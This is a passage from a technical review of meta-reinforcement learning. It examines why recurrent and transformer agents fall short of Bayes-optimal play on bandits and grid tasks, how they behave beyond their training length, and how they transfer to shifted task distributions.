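Up to 100 pulls, the recurrent agent matches or slightly beats the index policy. It can do better because the index policy is only near-optimal in finite episodes, and Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index values. The percentages for ten pulls are rough because the rewards are so small. At ten pulls, the bandits with 10 and 50 arms are the same problem, because no agent can try more than ten arms. The differences between those two rows therefore come from chance and imperfect training.

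At 500 pulls, the recurrent agent scores below both the index policy and UCB1, whose exploration constant Duan and colleagues tuned for each setting. With five arms, it trails the index policy by about four rewards, which could be chance because the 95% margin on SNAIL's score there is ±4.9. With 50 arms, the gap grows to 25, which is far too large to be chance. An agent that knew the best of the 50 arms from the start would average 490 rewards, so having to learn loses the index policy about 26 rewards and the recurrent agent 51. At 1,000 pulls, these losses grow to 36 and 133.

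Thompson sampling is a much easier benchmark to beat. It does badly with many arms and few pulls because it keeps trying new arms at random. The recurrent agent clearly beats it at 100 pulls and stays close to it or ahead at 500. An agent can therefore outperform a well-known algorithm and still be far from optimal. Wang and colleagues saw this to a smaller degree with two independent arms, where their agent beat Thompson sampling and UCB but earned less than the index policy.

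The last two rows also allow a test without a reference policy. An agent with 1,000 pulls could erase its memory after the first 500 and start again, which would earn twice the 500-pull score on average, so the Bayes-optimal agent must earn at least that much. Doubling the recurrent agent's 500-pull score of 438.9 gives 877.8, about 30 more than the recurrent agent trained on 1,000 pulls earned. SNAIL's 1,000-pull score of 889.8 is within the margin of error of twice its 500-pull score, so it gained little or nothing from remembering the first half. The index policy earned about 17 more than twice its 500-pull score. However, Duan and colleagues' table stops at 500 pulls, so the recurrent score for 1,000 comes from a separate run, whose training may have been less well tuned.

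Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in random environments with ten states and five actions, which an agent explores in repeated ten-step episodes. RL² beat every hand-written algorithm when it had 10, 25 or 50 episodes. With 75 and 100 episodes, an optimistic version of Thompson sampling did better than RL². At 100 episodes, the difference was 60 rewards out of about 1,970. That algorithm isn't Bayes-optimal either, so RL² fell at least 60 rewards short of the optimum. Duan and colleagues suggest that the outer reinforcement learning problem gets harder with more episodes.

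### Is the network or its training at fault?

To find out why the agent fell short on the bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues trained the same recurrent architecture to imitate the index policy's choices instead of learning from reward. It then matched the index policy on new tasks, so the network can represent a near-optimal policy and carry enough information through 500 pulls. The agent fell short because reinforcement learning did not find that policy.

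The architecture can still matter, because it can make a policy easier to find even if another architecture could also represent it. Mishra and colleagues argue that a recurrent network is a bottleneck because information has to pass through its hidden state one step at a time. They trained SNAIL with the same family of reinforcement learning algorithm, and it closed 44% of the gap between the recurrent agent and the index policy at 1,000 pulls, but only 15% at 500 pulls with 50 arms.

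Petrov, Vyas and Janson (2024) separate the two explanations more directly in *Transformers can reinforcement learn to approximate Gittins Index*. They trained a small transformer, with about half a million parameters, on the same kind of bandit using reward alone. A transformer can attend to every past pull, so a recurrent bottleneck can't explain its failures. It still fell short, and it scored below the 2016 recurrent agent in all six settings that both papers cover.

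The trained transformer treated identical arms differently. When the arms' labels were swapped and the evidence was otherwise the same, its choice probabilities didn't swap to match. Some asymmetry is harmless, because an optimal agent may always start with arm 1 when all arms are equally good. But once the evidence for the arms differs, the better choice can't depend on their labels. Petrov and colleagues found that sharp drops in reward during training usually occurred when the network became biased towards certain arms.

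Two corrections have been tried. One adds a penalty during training whenever relabelling the arms changes the network's output in the wrong way, without changing the architecture. The other builds in the symmetry by running the network on K relabelled copies of the history, translating the K answers back to the original labels, and averaging them.

| Pulls | Arms | Gittins index | Plain transformer | With penalty | Symmetry built in |
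|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

With ten arms and 100 pulls, the penalty alone brought the transformer up to the index policy's score. The penalty doesn't change what the network can compute, so the plain transformer could have represented that solution too, but training found a worse one. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, the penalty didn't help and made training less stable. Building in the symmetry closed about four-fifths of the gap there, but it also changed the computation, so this result is weaker evidence that the plain network could represent the optimum.

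The result also bears on the counting argument, because the symmetrical version learned faster and more reliably from fewer independent episodes. To save memory, Petrov and colleagues gave it K times fewer per training step, which at 50 arms meant 100 instead of 5,000. The plain transformer lacked a way to apply what it learned about one arm to the others, and much more data of the same kind might not have made up for that. Petrov and colleagues suggest that larger networks or batches might help training escape the asymmetric solutions, but they didn't explore this fully. They also didn't test recurrent agents, which may fall short at 500 pulls for other reasons.

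### Why long episodes are hard to learn from

One such reason is specific to how recurrent networks learn. The training algorithm improves the network's memory by tracing each error backward through the memory updates that preceded it. Over a long episode this is slow and takes a lot of computer memory, so many implementations cut the experience into pieces of fixed length. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, truncated backpropagation through time. The algorithm saves the recurrent state at the start of each piece, so the agent still remembers what came before, but it doesn't trace errors back past that point.

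Suppose the pieces are 50 pulls long and an arm wins on pull 30. Even if remembering that win would help the agent choose well on pull 400, no error signal from pull 400 can reach the memory update at pull 30. The network may still store the win because it was useful within the first 50 pulls, but nothing directly trains it to keep the information for longer. Rewards beyond the boundary still influence training through an estimate of future reward at the end of each piece, but that estimate is based on whatever the memory has kept.

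How much truncation harms performance depends on the task. On a set of simulated control tasks, Lu and colleagues got the best results when the pieces were as long as the longest episode, 1,000 steps, both for an LSTM and for their own architecture. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports only small improvements as its training context grew from 2 to 32 steps, and describes the harm from training on partial episodes as usually minor. Those tasks may need only recent observations. Truncation can do more harm in a bandit with 50 arms, because an arm's early results can matter hundreds of pulls later.

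Even without truncation, chance can hide the value of an early choice. Suppose the agent has an arm that wins 90% of the time, and trying one more unfamiliar arm would raise its expected total by 0.5. If 90 pulls follow, the total has a standard deviation of about 2.8 from chance alone. To distinguish the gain from chance at two standard errors, the algorithm needs about 260 episodes in which the agent tries the arm and 260 in which it doesn't. If 450 pulls follow, it needs about 1,300 of each to detect the same gain.

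The benefit of finding a clearly better arm grows in proportion to the pulls that remain, while the noise grows only with their square root, so longer episodes don't make that discovery harder to credit. They do make it harder to credit choices whose benefit stays small, such as whether to test a 20th arm after finding a good one among the first 19. A bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls contains many of these choices, and together they can account for a large loss.

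Training algorithms reduce this noise by relying less on distant rewards and more on a learned estimate of future reward. Petrov and colleagues, for example, start with a setting that gives a surprise three pulls later at most 3% of the weight of an immediate one, then gradually raise the setting until distant rewards count properly. While the learned estimate is poor, this approach undervalues exploration. Duan and colleagues' imitation experiment is consistent with the idea that assigning credit is the difficulty, because an imitator is given the right answer at every pull and doesn't have to infer it from the final total. But imitation also removes the exploration trap that Norman and Clune described, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

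The memory can also lose precision over time. A memory unit that keeps 99% of its content at each step retains 37% of an old result after 100 steps but only 0.7% after 500. Keeping 99.9% would leave 61% after 500 steps, so a small error in the learned forgetting rate can matter greatly in long tasks. The units of a GRU, the type of recurrent layer that Duan and colleagues used, also stay between −1 and 1. A unit that moves towards 1 with every win eventually saturates, so its values after 400 and 420 wins are almost the same. This loss may be harmless, because after hundreds of pulls an exact count rarely changes the best choice. The agent can lose more reward by forgetting that an arm was poor or that it never tried the arm.

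### What happens when the network receives value estimates

One way to compensate for an unreliable memory is to calculate a summary of the agent's experience outside the network. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) adds an ordinary reinforcement learning procedure that restarts in each task. The procedure uses the agent's experience so far to estimate average rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, then calculates how much future reward each action would bring if the agent acted well afterwards. At every step, the network receives these value estimates for the agent's current state, the number of times the agent has tried each action there, and the usual history.

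The baseline in these experiments is RL² with a transformer in place of the recurrent network, so the results are only a point of comparison for recurrent agents. On five-armed bandits, the additional inputs barely raised the score, from 76.9 to 77.5 for 100 pulls and from 392.1 to 393.2 for 500 pulls.

Bhatia and colleagues also trained a network with no memory, which received only the value estimates and the counts. In a win-or-lose bandit, an arm's value estimate is its average reward, so together with the count it gives the exact numbers of wins and losses. The agent therefore always had correct sufficient statistics. It scored 75.2 and 391.8, whereas the index policy scored 78.3 and 405.8 on the same kind of bandit in Duan and colleagues' tests. The two papers drew different test tasks, but the gaps are more than four times the chance error. An agent given perfect counts therefore still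 has to learn how to act on them.

The additional inputs helped more in the random environments with ten states. Both methods performed similarly up to about 500 steps. With longer budgets, the agent with value estimates earned a growing share of what an agent that knew the environment would earn, while the RL² transformer's share fell. Bhatia and colleagues trained separate agents for each budget, so running past the trained length can't explain the decline. The decline is also clear evidence of a departure from Bayes-optimality, because an optimal agent's share can't fall when the budget doubles. As in the bandit with 1,000 pulls, an agent with twice the time could erase its memory halfway and earn at least the same share as before.

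In tasks where the agent had to find a goal among obstacles, Bhatia and colleagues found a larger gap on a 13×13 grid with 350 steps than on an 11×11 grid with 250. The agent with value estimates reached the transformer's final performance with 30% as much training on the larger grid and 50% as much on the smaller one. The paper also reports results on altered tasks, which involve the separate problem of a wrong prior.

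Ordinary value estimates keep improving because they are running averages of all the results so far. The nth result moves the average 1/n of the way towards that result, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For an arm that wins half the time, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.016 after 1,000. The same formula works at every n, and the average remains a single number however long the task lasts.

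A recurrent network has to learn such an update from reward, and might learn one that works well only for the lengths it trained on. If its step size stops shrinking at 2%, for instance, its estimate of a steady arm never becomes more precise than an average of 99 results, however long the episode runs, because new results keep displacing old ones. A transformer avoids this kind of forgetting but has to process a list of past steps, which Bhatia and colleagues argue becomes harder as the list grows.

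Value estimates describe how to exploit what the agent knows, so the network still has to learn when to explore. They also do not include the training prior, which helps explain why they add little in short tasks, where the prior matters most. They are not always sufficient statistics either. For example, if an arm's rewards vary by an unknown amount, the average and the count do not capture that variation.

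### Running past the trained length

All the agents so far were tested at the length they trained on. Running an agent for longer is a different test, because its training objective gives no weight to rewards after the training horizon. Poor behaviour there isn't strictly a departure from Bayes-optimality for the original problem. For example, an agent that is optimal for 500 pulls has almost no reason to explore near the end, so if it continues to 1,000 it may stay with the arm it has. But if reward falls below the level the agent had already reached in the same task, the memory, or the way the network uses it, has probably broken down.

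Mikulik and colleagues extended their easy 20-step tasks by only ten steps. Lu and colleagues doubled the length of a harder task, training agents with 16 attempts per task and then giving them 32. The agent has to balance a pole on a cart without seeing any velocities. Random transformations scramble the observations and controls, so the agent must relearn what its actions do in each task.

The GRU agent seemed to have overfitted to the training horizon, while an agent with a structured state-space model kept improving after the 16th attempt. The state-space model is also a recurrent network, but each layer updates its memory xₙ by a linear rule, xₙ = A·xₙ₋₁ + B·uₙ, where uₙ is the new input and A and B are learned matrices that are fixed across steps. Recurrent agents therefore don't all fail at the same point. The linear update may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't establish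 this, because the architectures differ in other ways and each result rests on only four training runs.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) offers an explanation from sequence prediction. A network trained on sequences of length T learns to use the memory states that arise before step T. If later steps produce different states, the network has not been trained to respond to them. The remedy is to start some training sequences from memory states other than the usual blank one. After only 100 further training steps of this kind, the models handled sequences 32,000 steps long. One of them was a version of the Mamba-2 language model originally trained on sequences of length 2,048.

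Truncated backpropagation was one of the methods that worked, because it starts each piece of a sequence from the memory that the previous piece left. The technique can therefore help a model cope with the states that long periods produce, even though it can also make it harder to learn what to store over those periods. However, these models only predicted sequences. An agent that runs for longer also has to decide what to explore, and stable memory states don't guarantee that it will.

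Agents that read stored steps directly can deteriorate too. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent searches a dark room while trying to keep a separate cost for unsafe behaviour low. One version trained on 300 steps (about ten episodes) and another on 1,500 steps (about 50 episodes). Both then ran for 50 episodes with a window of the latest 1,500 steps.

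| Training length | Return, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 10 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 0.532 | 1.148 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 0.980 | 2.384 | 0.617 |

The agent with the shorter training length lost more than a third of its return and incurred four times the cost, even though it had more and more information about the room. Its lead at episode 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the other agent learned less well, since an agent trained to act over 50 episodes can benefit from exploring more in the first ten.

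*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests the longest extension, running agents trained on 500-step tasks for 4,000 steps. Its own agent is a hybrid in which a transformer reads up to 32 recent steps exactly, uses them and the old summary to write a new summary of fixed size, and then clears the steps. The agent rewrites the summary 15 times in 500 steps and 124 times in 4,000, so rewriting errors have far more opportunity to accumulate than in training.

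The hybrid maintained its performance over all 4,000 steps and finished ahead of every alternative, including a GRU. Agents whose memory grew with the task, such as a transformer with the full history, deteriorated. A version of the hybrid that added each update to the old summary was less stable than the one that replaced the summary completely. Repeated additions can push the numbers in memory further and further from the range that occurred in training, whereas replacement keeps them within fixed limits.

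In one of the tasks, the agent repeatedly looks for a hidden key and a door. Once it has found both, it only has to remember where they are, so steady performance in an unchanged room doesn't show that it is still learning. Wang, Xue and colleagues therefore also changed the layout every 500 steps without clearing the agent's memory. The hybrid adapted to the new layouts better than the GRU and the agents with growing memories did, so it was still updating its summary. But Bayes-optimality for the training tasks doesn't require this ability. The layout never changed within a training task, so an agent that was Bayes-optimal for those tasks would have no reason to expect that the door could move.

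## What do agents do on tasks outside their training distribution?

Meta-trained agents often score badly on tasks that differ from their training tasks, but the Bayes-optimal agent for the same training prior might score badly on them too. Only one of the experiments below compared the trained agent with that Bayes-optimal agent. For several others, a short calculation shows what the Bayes-optimal agent would have done. Based on these comparisons, some of the low scores come from correct inference with a prior that doesn't fit the test task, while others are real departures from Bayes-optimal behaviour.

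### Rare tasks that training still allows

The mildest change alters only how often each kind of task occurs, keeping every test task within the support of the training distribution. Petrov and colleagues tested this on two-armed bandits with a transformer, so their result is only a point of comparison for recurrent agents. In training, they drew both arms' win probabilities from Beta(10,10), which clusters around 0.5. An arm's win probability has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being above 6/7, and likewise of being below 1/7. They then tested the transformer on bandits with arms in these extreme ranges.

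Petrov and colleagues compared the transformer with the Gittins index for the same Beta(10,10) prior, which is the right comparison. The transformer's discounted regret with this prior was 0.64, against 0.62 for the index and 0.84 for Thompson sampling. On the extreme bandits, they report that the transformer generalised about as well as the index. They base this on maps of how often the two chose different arms after the same history, with early pulls weighted more heavily. These maps also count different choices between equally good arms as disagreements.

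The transformer's choices differed most from the index's when both arms won very often, and there it earned more reward than the index. If the first arm keeps winning, the exact agent for Beta(10,10) has little reason to try the second, because two excellent arms are almost impossible under its prior (about one bandit in 100 million). The transformer seems to explore more in this situation, which helps when the second arm is slightly better. So it probably benefited from departing from the Bayes-optimal policy, but on bandits that contribute almost nothing to its training objective.

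One reason for the good match elsewhere is that rare tasks can produce histories that also occur in training. An arm that wins 90% of the time gives at least 18 wins in 20 pulls about two-thirds of the time. Such arms hardly ever occur under Beta(10,10), but about one in 200 training arms would produce at least 18 wins in 20 pulls, mostly by luck. The network can therefore learn to respond to these results without training on the arms that typically cause them. The first 20 pulls also account for 88% of the total weight if the discount factor is 0.9, which the paper mentions as an example.

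Extreme arms were rare in training but not absent. The paper describes batches of 5,000 episodes for tasks of 100 pulls, and usually 1,000 to 5,000 training steps. With those settings, training would include about 2,000 to 9,000 bandits with at least one extreme arm.

The update rule also helps because it is smooth. Under Beta(10,10), the estimated win probability after w wins in n pulls is (w+10)/(n+20). For a fixed n, this is a straight line in w, so a network that has learned the line from balanced results only has to extend it to lopsided ones. Small errors in the extension rarely change which arm the agent chooses. After 18 wins in 20 pulls, the correct estimate is 0.70, and an agent that estimates 0.65 or 0.80 will usually still prefer that arm to an untried one with a mean of 0.50.

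A network that extrapolates smoothly can still be wrong on rare histories. In the earlier example with two possible coins, extending the pattern from common histories could make a network's output exceed 0.5, the correct maximum. How well a network handles rare histories therefore depends on whether the correct rule for them resembles a simple extension of what it learned from common ones.

Bhatia and colleagues also changed the proportions of tasks when they compared a transformer version of RL² with RL³, which receives additional value estimates. They trained both on five-armed bandits with uniformly distributed win probabilities, then tested them on bandits with probabilities drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and spread 0.5. With 500 pulls, the RL² transformer scored 430.2 and RL³ scored 434.9, each with a standard error of 2.8. Both had scored about 392 on the training distribution.

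The higher scores mostly reflect easier tasks. If 0.5 is the standard deviation and values are clipped to between 0 and 1, 58% of the test bandits have an arm that always wins. An agent that knew the best arm would then average about 453, so the RL² transformer lost about 23 rewards per task by not knowing it, compared with about 25 on the training distribution. Bhatia and colleagues didn't run the exact agent for the uniform prior, which might have lost less on these easier bandits. The scores therefore don't show whether the transformer departed further from that agent after the change.

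They made a similar change to their random environments with ten states. In training, every possible set of transition probabilities was equally likely, while the test favoured sets in which a few next states were much more likely than the rest. RL³ did better than the RL² transformer on the changed tasks, and its lead grew with the number of steps. But its lead also grew this way on unchanged tasks, where a wrong prior can't be the cause. The results may largely reflect the RL² transformer's existing difficulty with long tasks.

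### Four kinds of bandit with the same optimal policy

Wang and colleagues ran the earliest tests on changed distributions in 2016. They used two-armed bandits in which the win probabilities of the two arms add to 1, so a win on one arm is also evidence against the other. The arms win 90% and 10% of the time in the easy version, 75% and 25% in the medium version, and 60% and 40% in the hard version. A fourth version draws the first arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained recurrent agents on each of these four versions and on bandits with independent arms, then tested every agent on all five.

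These agents were compared with the Gittins index, UCB and Thompson sampling, none of which uses the link between the arms. The exact agent wasn't computed for any of the linked versions, though it is easy to derive in this case.

A win on arm A has the same probability as a loss on arm B, so both are equally strong evidence that A is the better arm. The agent learns the same amount from either arm and never has to give up reward to learn more, so it should choose the arm that currently looks better. For any prior that treats the two arms alike, this is the arm favoured by most of the results so far. Wins on A and losses on B favour A, while losses on A and wins on B favour B.

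The same majority rule is optimal for all four linked versions. One win on A multiplies the odds that A is better by 9 in the easy version, 3 in the medium one and 1.5 in the hard one, but the agent doesn't need these odds to choose an arm. An agent that is exactly optimal for one linked version is therefore also optimal for the other three, even when tested on win probabilities that never occurred in its training.

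Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other linked versions. This is clear evidence of a departure from Bayes-optimal behaviour, because the exact agent for the hard version would not have. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the training problem may be responsible. That seems likely, since choosing the better arm raises the chance of a win by only 20 percentage points in the hard version, compared with 80 in the easy one. Training on the hard version therefore gives a much weaker signal about which choices are good.

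Agents trained on medium-difficulty bandits did as well on hard bandits as agents trained on hard ones, or slightly better. If the hard-trained agents had been optimal on hard bandits, no other agent could have beaten them there except by chance. Wang and colleagues report average regret over 150 test episodes for the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so small differences between agents may mean little.

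The agents trained on easier versions extended majority rule well. After ten pulls, the results are evenly split between the arms in 20% of hard bandits but only 0.15% of easy ones, so an agent trained on easy bandits rarely encounters long, balanced records. Even so, agents trained on the easy and medium versions did well when the win probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues report good transfer from the easier versions to the hard one. Majority rule is simple enough that a network can apply it to histories it rarely saw in training.

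Agents trained on independent arms did worse on the linked bandits than agents trained on linked ones. This doesn't show that they departed from optimal behaviour under their training prior, because the exact agent for that prior would also lose reward on this task. After two wins and a loss on arm A, the results favour A in any linked bandit, so the optimal agent stays with it. With many pulls left, the exact agent for independent, uniform arms instead tries arm B, as in the earlier worked example. Its prior treats the arms as unrelated, so it uses a pull to learn what it could have inferred from A's results.

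### Parameters beyond the trained range

The exact Bayes-optimal agent may be unable to learn about a change in a feature that was fixed across its training tasks. In one of two transfer tests, Kuo and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the dynamic Tiger task with sounds that were accurate 70% of the time, then raised the accuracy to 80% without further training. The recurrent RL² agent scored −25.56 ± 1.80, while the agent whose memory learned by prediction scored −15.94 ± 3.82. They call the second score near-optimal and attribute the difference to better representations of the task.

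They didn't report the score of an exact agent that still assumes 70% accuracy. This is the missing comparison, because such an agent would misjudge the new sounds even though its calculations were correct. Under the training accuracy, one sound multiplies the odds for the indicated side by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Under the test accuracy, the correct factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4. With the tiger's 10% chance of changing sides at each step included, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs after several sounds from the same side:

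| Matching sounds in a row | Certainty if the agent assumes 70% accuracy | Correct certainty at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 92% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 90% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 96% |

An agent that opens a door only at the 91% threshold explained earlier would need two matching sounds if it used the correct accuracy, but five if it used the accuracy from training. It would therefore lose reward by listening longer than necessary throughout the test. More experience wouldn't correct this, because every training task had the same accuracy and the agent's prior includes no other. Every sequence of sounds is still possible under that prior, so the agent's posterior is always defined, but it is systematically too cautious.

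If the exact agent scored around −16 in this test, RL²'s lower score would be a departure from Bayes-optimal behaviour. If the exact agent scored around −25, RL² could be close to optimal for its training prior, and the predictive agent would have departed from Bayes-optimal behaviour and scored better for it. RL² was already below the optimum at 70% accuracy, so part of its shortfall in this test may not be due to the new task.

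An agent that only listens and never opens a door provides a baseline for the two transfer scores. Dynamic Tiger episodes last 30 to 40 steps, and each act of listening gives −1, so this agent would score between −30 and −40 without discounting. Kuo and colleagues say that they discount returns by a factor of 0.95 per step, which would make its score about −16 to −17. If the two transfer scores are discounted this way, the predictive agent did about as well as the agent that only listens, and RL² did considerably worse.

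The other transfer test used the oracle bandit, in which one arm's reward identifies the target arm. The agents trained first on tasks with arms 1 to 5, then on tasks with arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the second set much faster than RL². But both agents could change their weights during the second set, so the test measures how much the first training helped with the second, not how an agent with fixed weights infers an unfamiliar task.

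A Bayes-optimal agent for the first set of tasks wouldn't be a reference for behaviour at the start of the second. If the target was always among the first five arms in the first training, the oracle had zero probability of giving a reward of 0.8, which indicates arm 8. No response to that reward can therefore count as a departure from Bayes-optimal behaviour under the first training prior.

Bhatia and colleagues' grid worlds contain a case similar to Tiger. The agent must find a goal while avoiding dangerous squares, and on ordinary squares it slips sideways with a probability of 0.2. The five test variations made movement reliable, added obstacles, added slippery squares, added dangerous squares, or placed the goal only in corners. RL³ beat the RL² transformer on all five. Reliable movement improved both agents' scores, but RL³'s score rose by 80% more. Extra slippery squares lowered both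 scores by about the same amount.

An exact agent that had learned a fixed slip probability of 0.2 would do better with reliable movement, because it would no longer slip into danger. But it would still avoid narrow paths next to dangerous squares, however many moves it made without slipping. RL³'s value estimates come from the current task, so they can reflect the more reliable movement. Its larger improvement may therefore come partly from departing from the training prior. Bhatia and colleagues didn't run an exact agent on the grids, so we can't tell how much of the RL² transformer's lower score also comes from departing from Bayes-optimal behaviour.

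### Do agents keep improving on unfamiliar tasks?

A wrong prior would matter less if the agent could eventually learn any new task from experience. Researchers call a learning method consistent if, given enough data, it finds the best solution to any task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) argues that agents whose adaptation is entirely learned are not guaranteed to find that solution on unfamiliar tasks. Methods that keep adjusting their weights by gradient descent may cope better, because gradient descent is a general way to improve.

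Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether this difference matters in practice. They compared RL² and VariBAD with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which trains a network's starting weights so that gradient updates can quickly adapt it to a new task. All test tasks had zero probability in training. They also tested versions of RL² and VariBAD that kept updating all their weights on the test task.

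Their consistency score compares each agent with a network of the same kind trained from scratch on the test task:

score = (return after adaptation − return of an untrained network) / (return after training from scratch − return of an untrained network)

A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than an untrained network, and 1 means that it did as well as the network trained from scratch. The results are averages over all pairs of training and test distributions:

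| Change in the task | MAML | RL², fixed weights | RL², updated weights | VariBAD, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in another quarter of a circle | 0.80 | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Different target speed | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| From a target speed to running as far as possible | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
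| Different simulated body | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² was usually no better than an untrained network, and VariBAD's scores were similar, between −0.20 and 0.27. Updating the weights helped both considerably. However, the agents with fixed weights adapted over only a few episodes, while those with updated weights got much more practice on each test task. The comparison therefore reflects the amount of experience as well as the method.

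Xiong and colleagues didn't compute the exact agent for the training prior, which would be very difficult for most of these tasks. The circle task is simple enough to show why a low score isn't necessarily a departure from Bayes-optimal behaviour. The agent starts at the centre of a circle with a radius of 1, the goal is somewhere on the edge, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. Suppose all the training goals are in the left quarter and the agent moves 0.1 to the left. If movement is exact, its distance to any training goal is now between 0.90 and 0.93. Its distance to a goal in the right quarter is between 1.07 and 1.10, which no training task could produce. The posterior is then undefined, so the exact agent's behaviour is undefined too.

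RL² probably kept walking towards the places where it had found goals before. Suppose an agent trained on goals at the left goes to the middle of the left edge. It would be about 2 away from a goal on the right and 1.4 away from one at the top or bottom, while an agent at the centre would be 1 away from any goal. On the scale used here, the untrained network scores 0 and the one trained from scratch scores 1. If the untrained network stays near the centre and the one trained from scratch reaches the goal, the agent at the left edge would score about −1 for goals on the right and −0.4 for goals at the top or bottom. Its average over those three quarters would be about −0.6, not far from RL²'s −0.49.

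When the reward appears only near the goal, the exact agent would first search the quarter that contained the training goals, because its prior assigns no probability to anywhere else. If the goal is elsewhere, it would find nothing, and its posterior would become undefined only after it had searched the whole quarter. Theoretical consistency didn't help MAML in this task either. MAML explored only in the direction it had learned in training, so it never received a reward to learn from and scored exactly 0.

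Bayes-optimality and consistency are different goals. An exact Bayes-optimal agent that assumes observations in the Tiger task are 70% accurate will never learn that they are 80% accurate. Even on tasks its prior covers, it may permanently stop choosing the better arm of a bandit. A perfectly trained RL² agent can therefore fail to be consistent. Updating its weights may fix this, but the updated agent no longer follows its original training prior.

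### When a fixed agent beats gradient updates

Despite Xiong and colleagues' results, RL² can beat MAML on some changed tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz's 2026 survey reports this for the half cheetah, a simulated running robot, with target speeds outside the training distribution. The result comes from a chart in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022), which compared a new transformer agent with RL² and MAML.

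The exact reward gap between RL² and MAML is uncertain. In one passage, Hoppmann and Scholz read the chart as showing about −150 for RL² and no better than −400 for MAML. In another, they give about −100 for memory-based agents and −500 for MAML. RL² is well ahead in both readings. Hoppmann and Scholz suggest that its fast adaptation may be responsible, but say that the cause can't be determined from the published charts.

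This result needn't conflict with RL²'s score of 0.00 in Xiong and colleagues' speed test. Their score measures what an agent can achieve after a lot of practice, which favours gradient updates. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, RL² reached its level in the 2022 chart almost from the start. In only a few episodes, an agent that transfers imperfectly but immediately can earn more reward than one whose weights have barely changed.

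The size of the change may matter too. Xiong and colleagues averaged over six speed ranges, from running backwards at speeds of 2 to 3 to running forwards at the same speeds. A rule such as "run faster while the reward is low" could help an agent adapt from one forward range to the next, but not from running forwards to backwards. They did find that agents generally adapted better and faster when the training and test ranges were close together.

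Neither comparison shows how closely RL² followed its training prior. If the reward reveals the difference between the agent's speed and the target speed, an unfamiliar target can quickly produce a reward that was impossible in training. The prior doesn't define an optimal response to such a reward, so RL²'s success would be useful extrapolation by the network.

### New structure

The largest changes alter how parts of a task relate to each other. In Xiong and colleagues' most extreme test, agents moved between a half cheetah and a four-legged ant, which differ in body, controls and response to each action. RL² scored 0.00 with fixed weights. It scored 0.39 when it updated its weights, about half of what it scored with updates when only the target speed changed.

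Wang and colleagues' bandits provide a simpler case where we can calculate the effect of assuming the wrong structure. Agents trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent ones. An exact agent trained on linked arms would still apply majority rule to independent arms, counting each loss on one arm as evidence for the other. If arm A wins 10% of the time and arm B 30%, most pulls of either arm lose, so the agent switches back and forth indefinitely.

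In the long run, the agent's evidence for the two arms stays in balance, because each pull of A shifts the record towards B by an average of 0.8 and each pull of B shifts it towards A by an average of 0.4. The agent therefore pulls A, the worse arm, a third of the time and loses about 0.067 reward per pull compared with always choosing B. An agent that allowed for independent arms would eventually settle on B in most tasks. The exact agent can't, because under its prior the two arms are never both poor. Correct inference from the training prior therefore predicts the drop that Wang and colleagues observed, but without the exact agent's score we can't tell whether their networks lost more than the exact agent would have.

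A wrong structural prior may also explain some animal behaviour in laboratory tasks. *Recurrent Networks Endowed with Structural Priors Explain Suboptimal Animal Behavior* (Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues, 2023) studied rats that repeatedly chose between two options. The correct answers followed a partly predictable pattern. The rats used it after a correct choice but largely ignored it after an error, even though it was just as useful then.

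Recurrent networks trained directly on the two-choice task used the pattern after both correct choices and errors, and outperformed the rats. Molano-Mazón and colleagues also pretrained networks on tasks with more than two options, which they consider closer to natural conditions. These networks ignored the pattern after errors, as the rats did.

An error is more informative when there are fewer options. With two options, the agent can infer from an error that the other option was correct, so it can still reconstruct the whole sequence of correct answers. With eight, an error leaves seven possibilities. It therefore makes sense for an agent trained on many options to rely less on the sequence after an error, but doing so in a two-option task wastes information.

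Molano-Mazón and colleagues found that the networks still represented the pattern accurately after an error but temporarily stopped using it to choose. The behaviour is therefore compatible with a strategy learned for the earlier tasks, but this doesn't prove that the strategy was Bayes-optimal. If training included two-option tasks that the network could recognise, a Bayes-optimal agent would use the information from an error in those tasks, and ignoring it would be a departure. If training never included two-option tasks, the habit could be harmless under the training prior and reduce performance only in the laboratory.

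## Can the training distribution predict how an agent will generalise?

The training distribution predicts an agent's choices well on small tasks that training covers thoroughly. It often isn't enough to predict them on unfamiliar tasks, because two networks trained on the same distribution can generalise differently if one is larger or trained for longer.

### The forecast and how it fails

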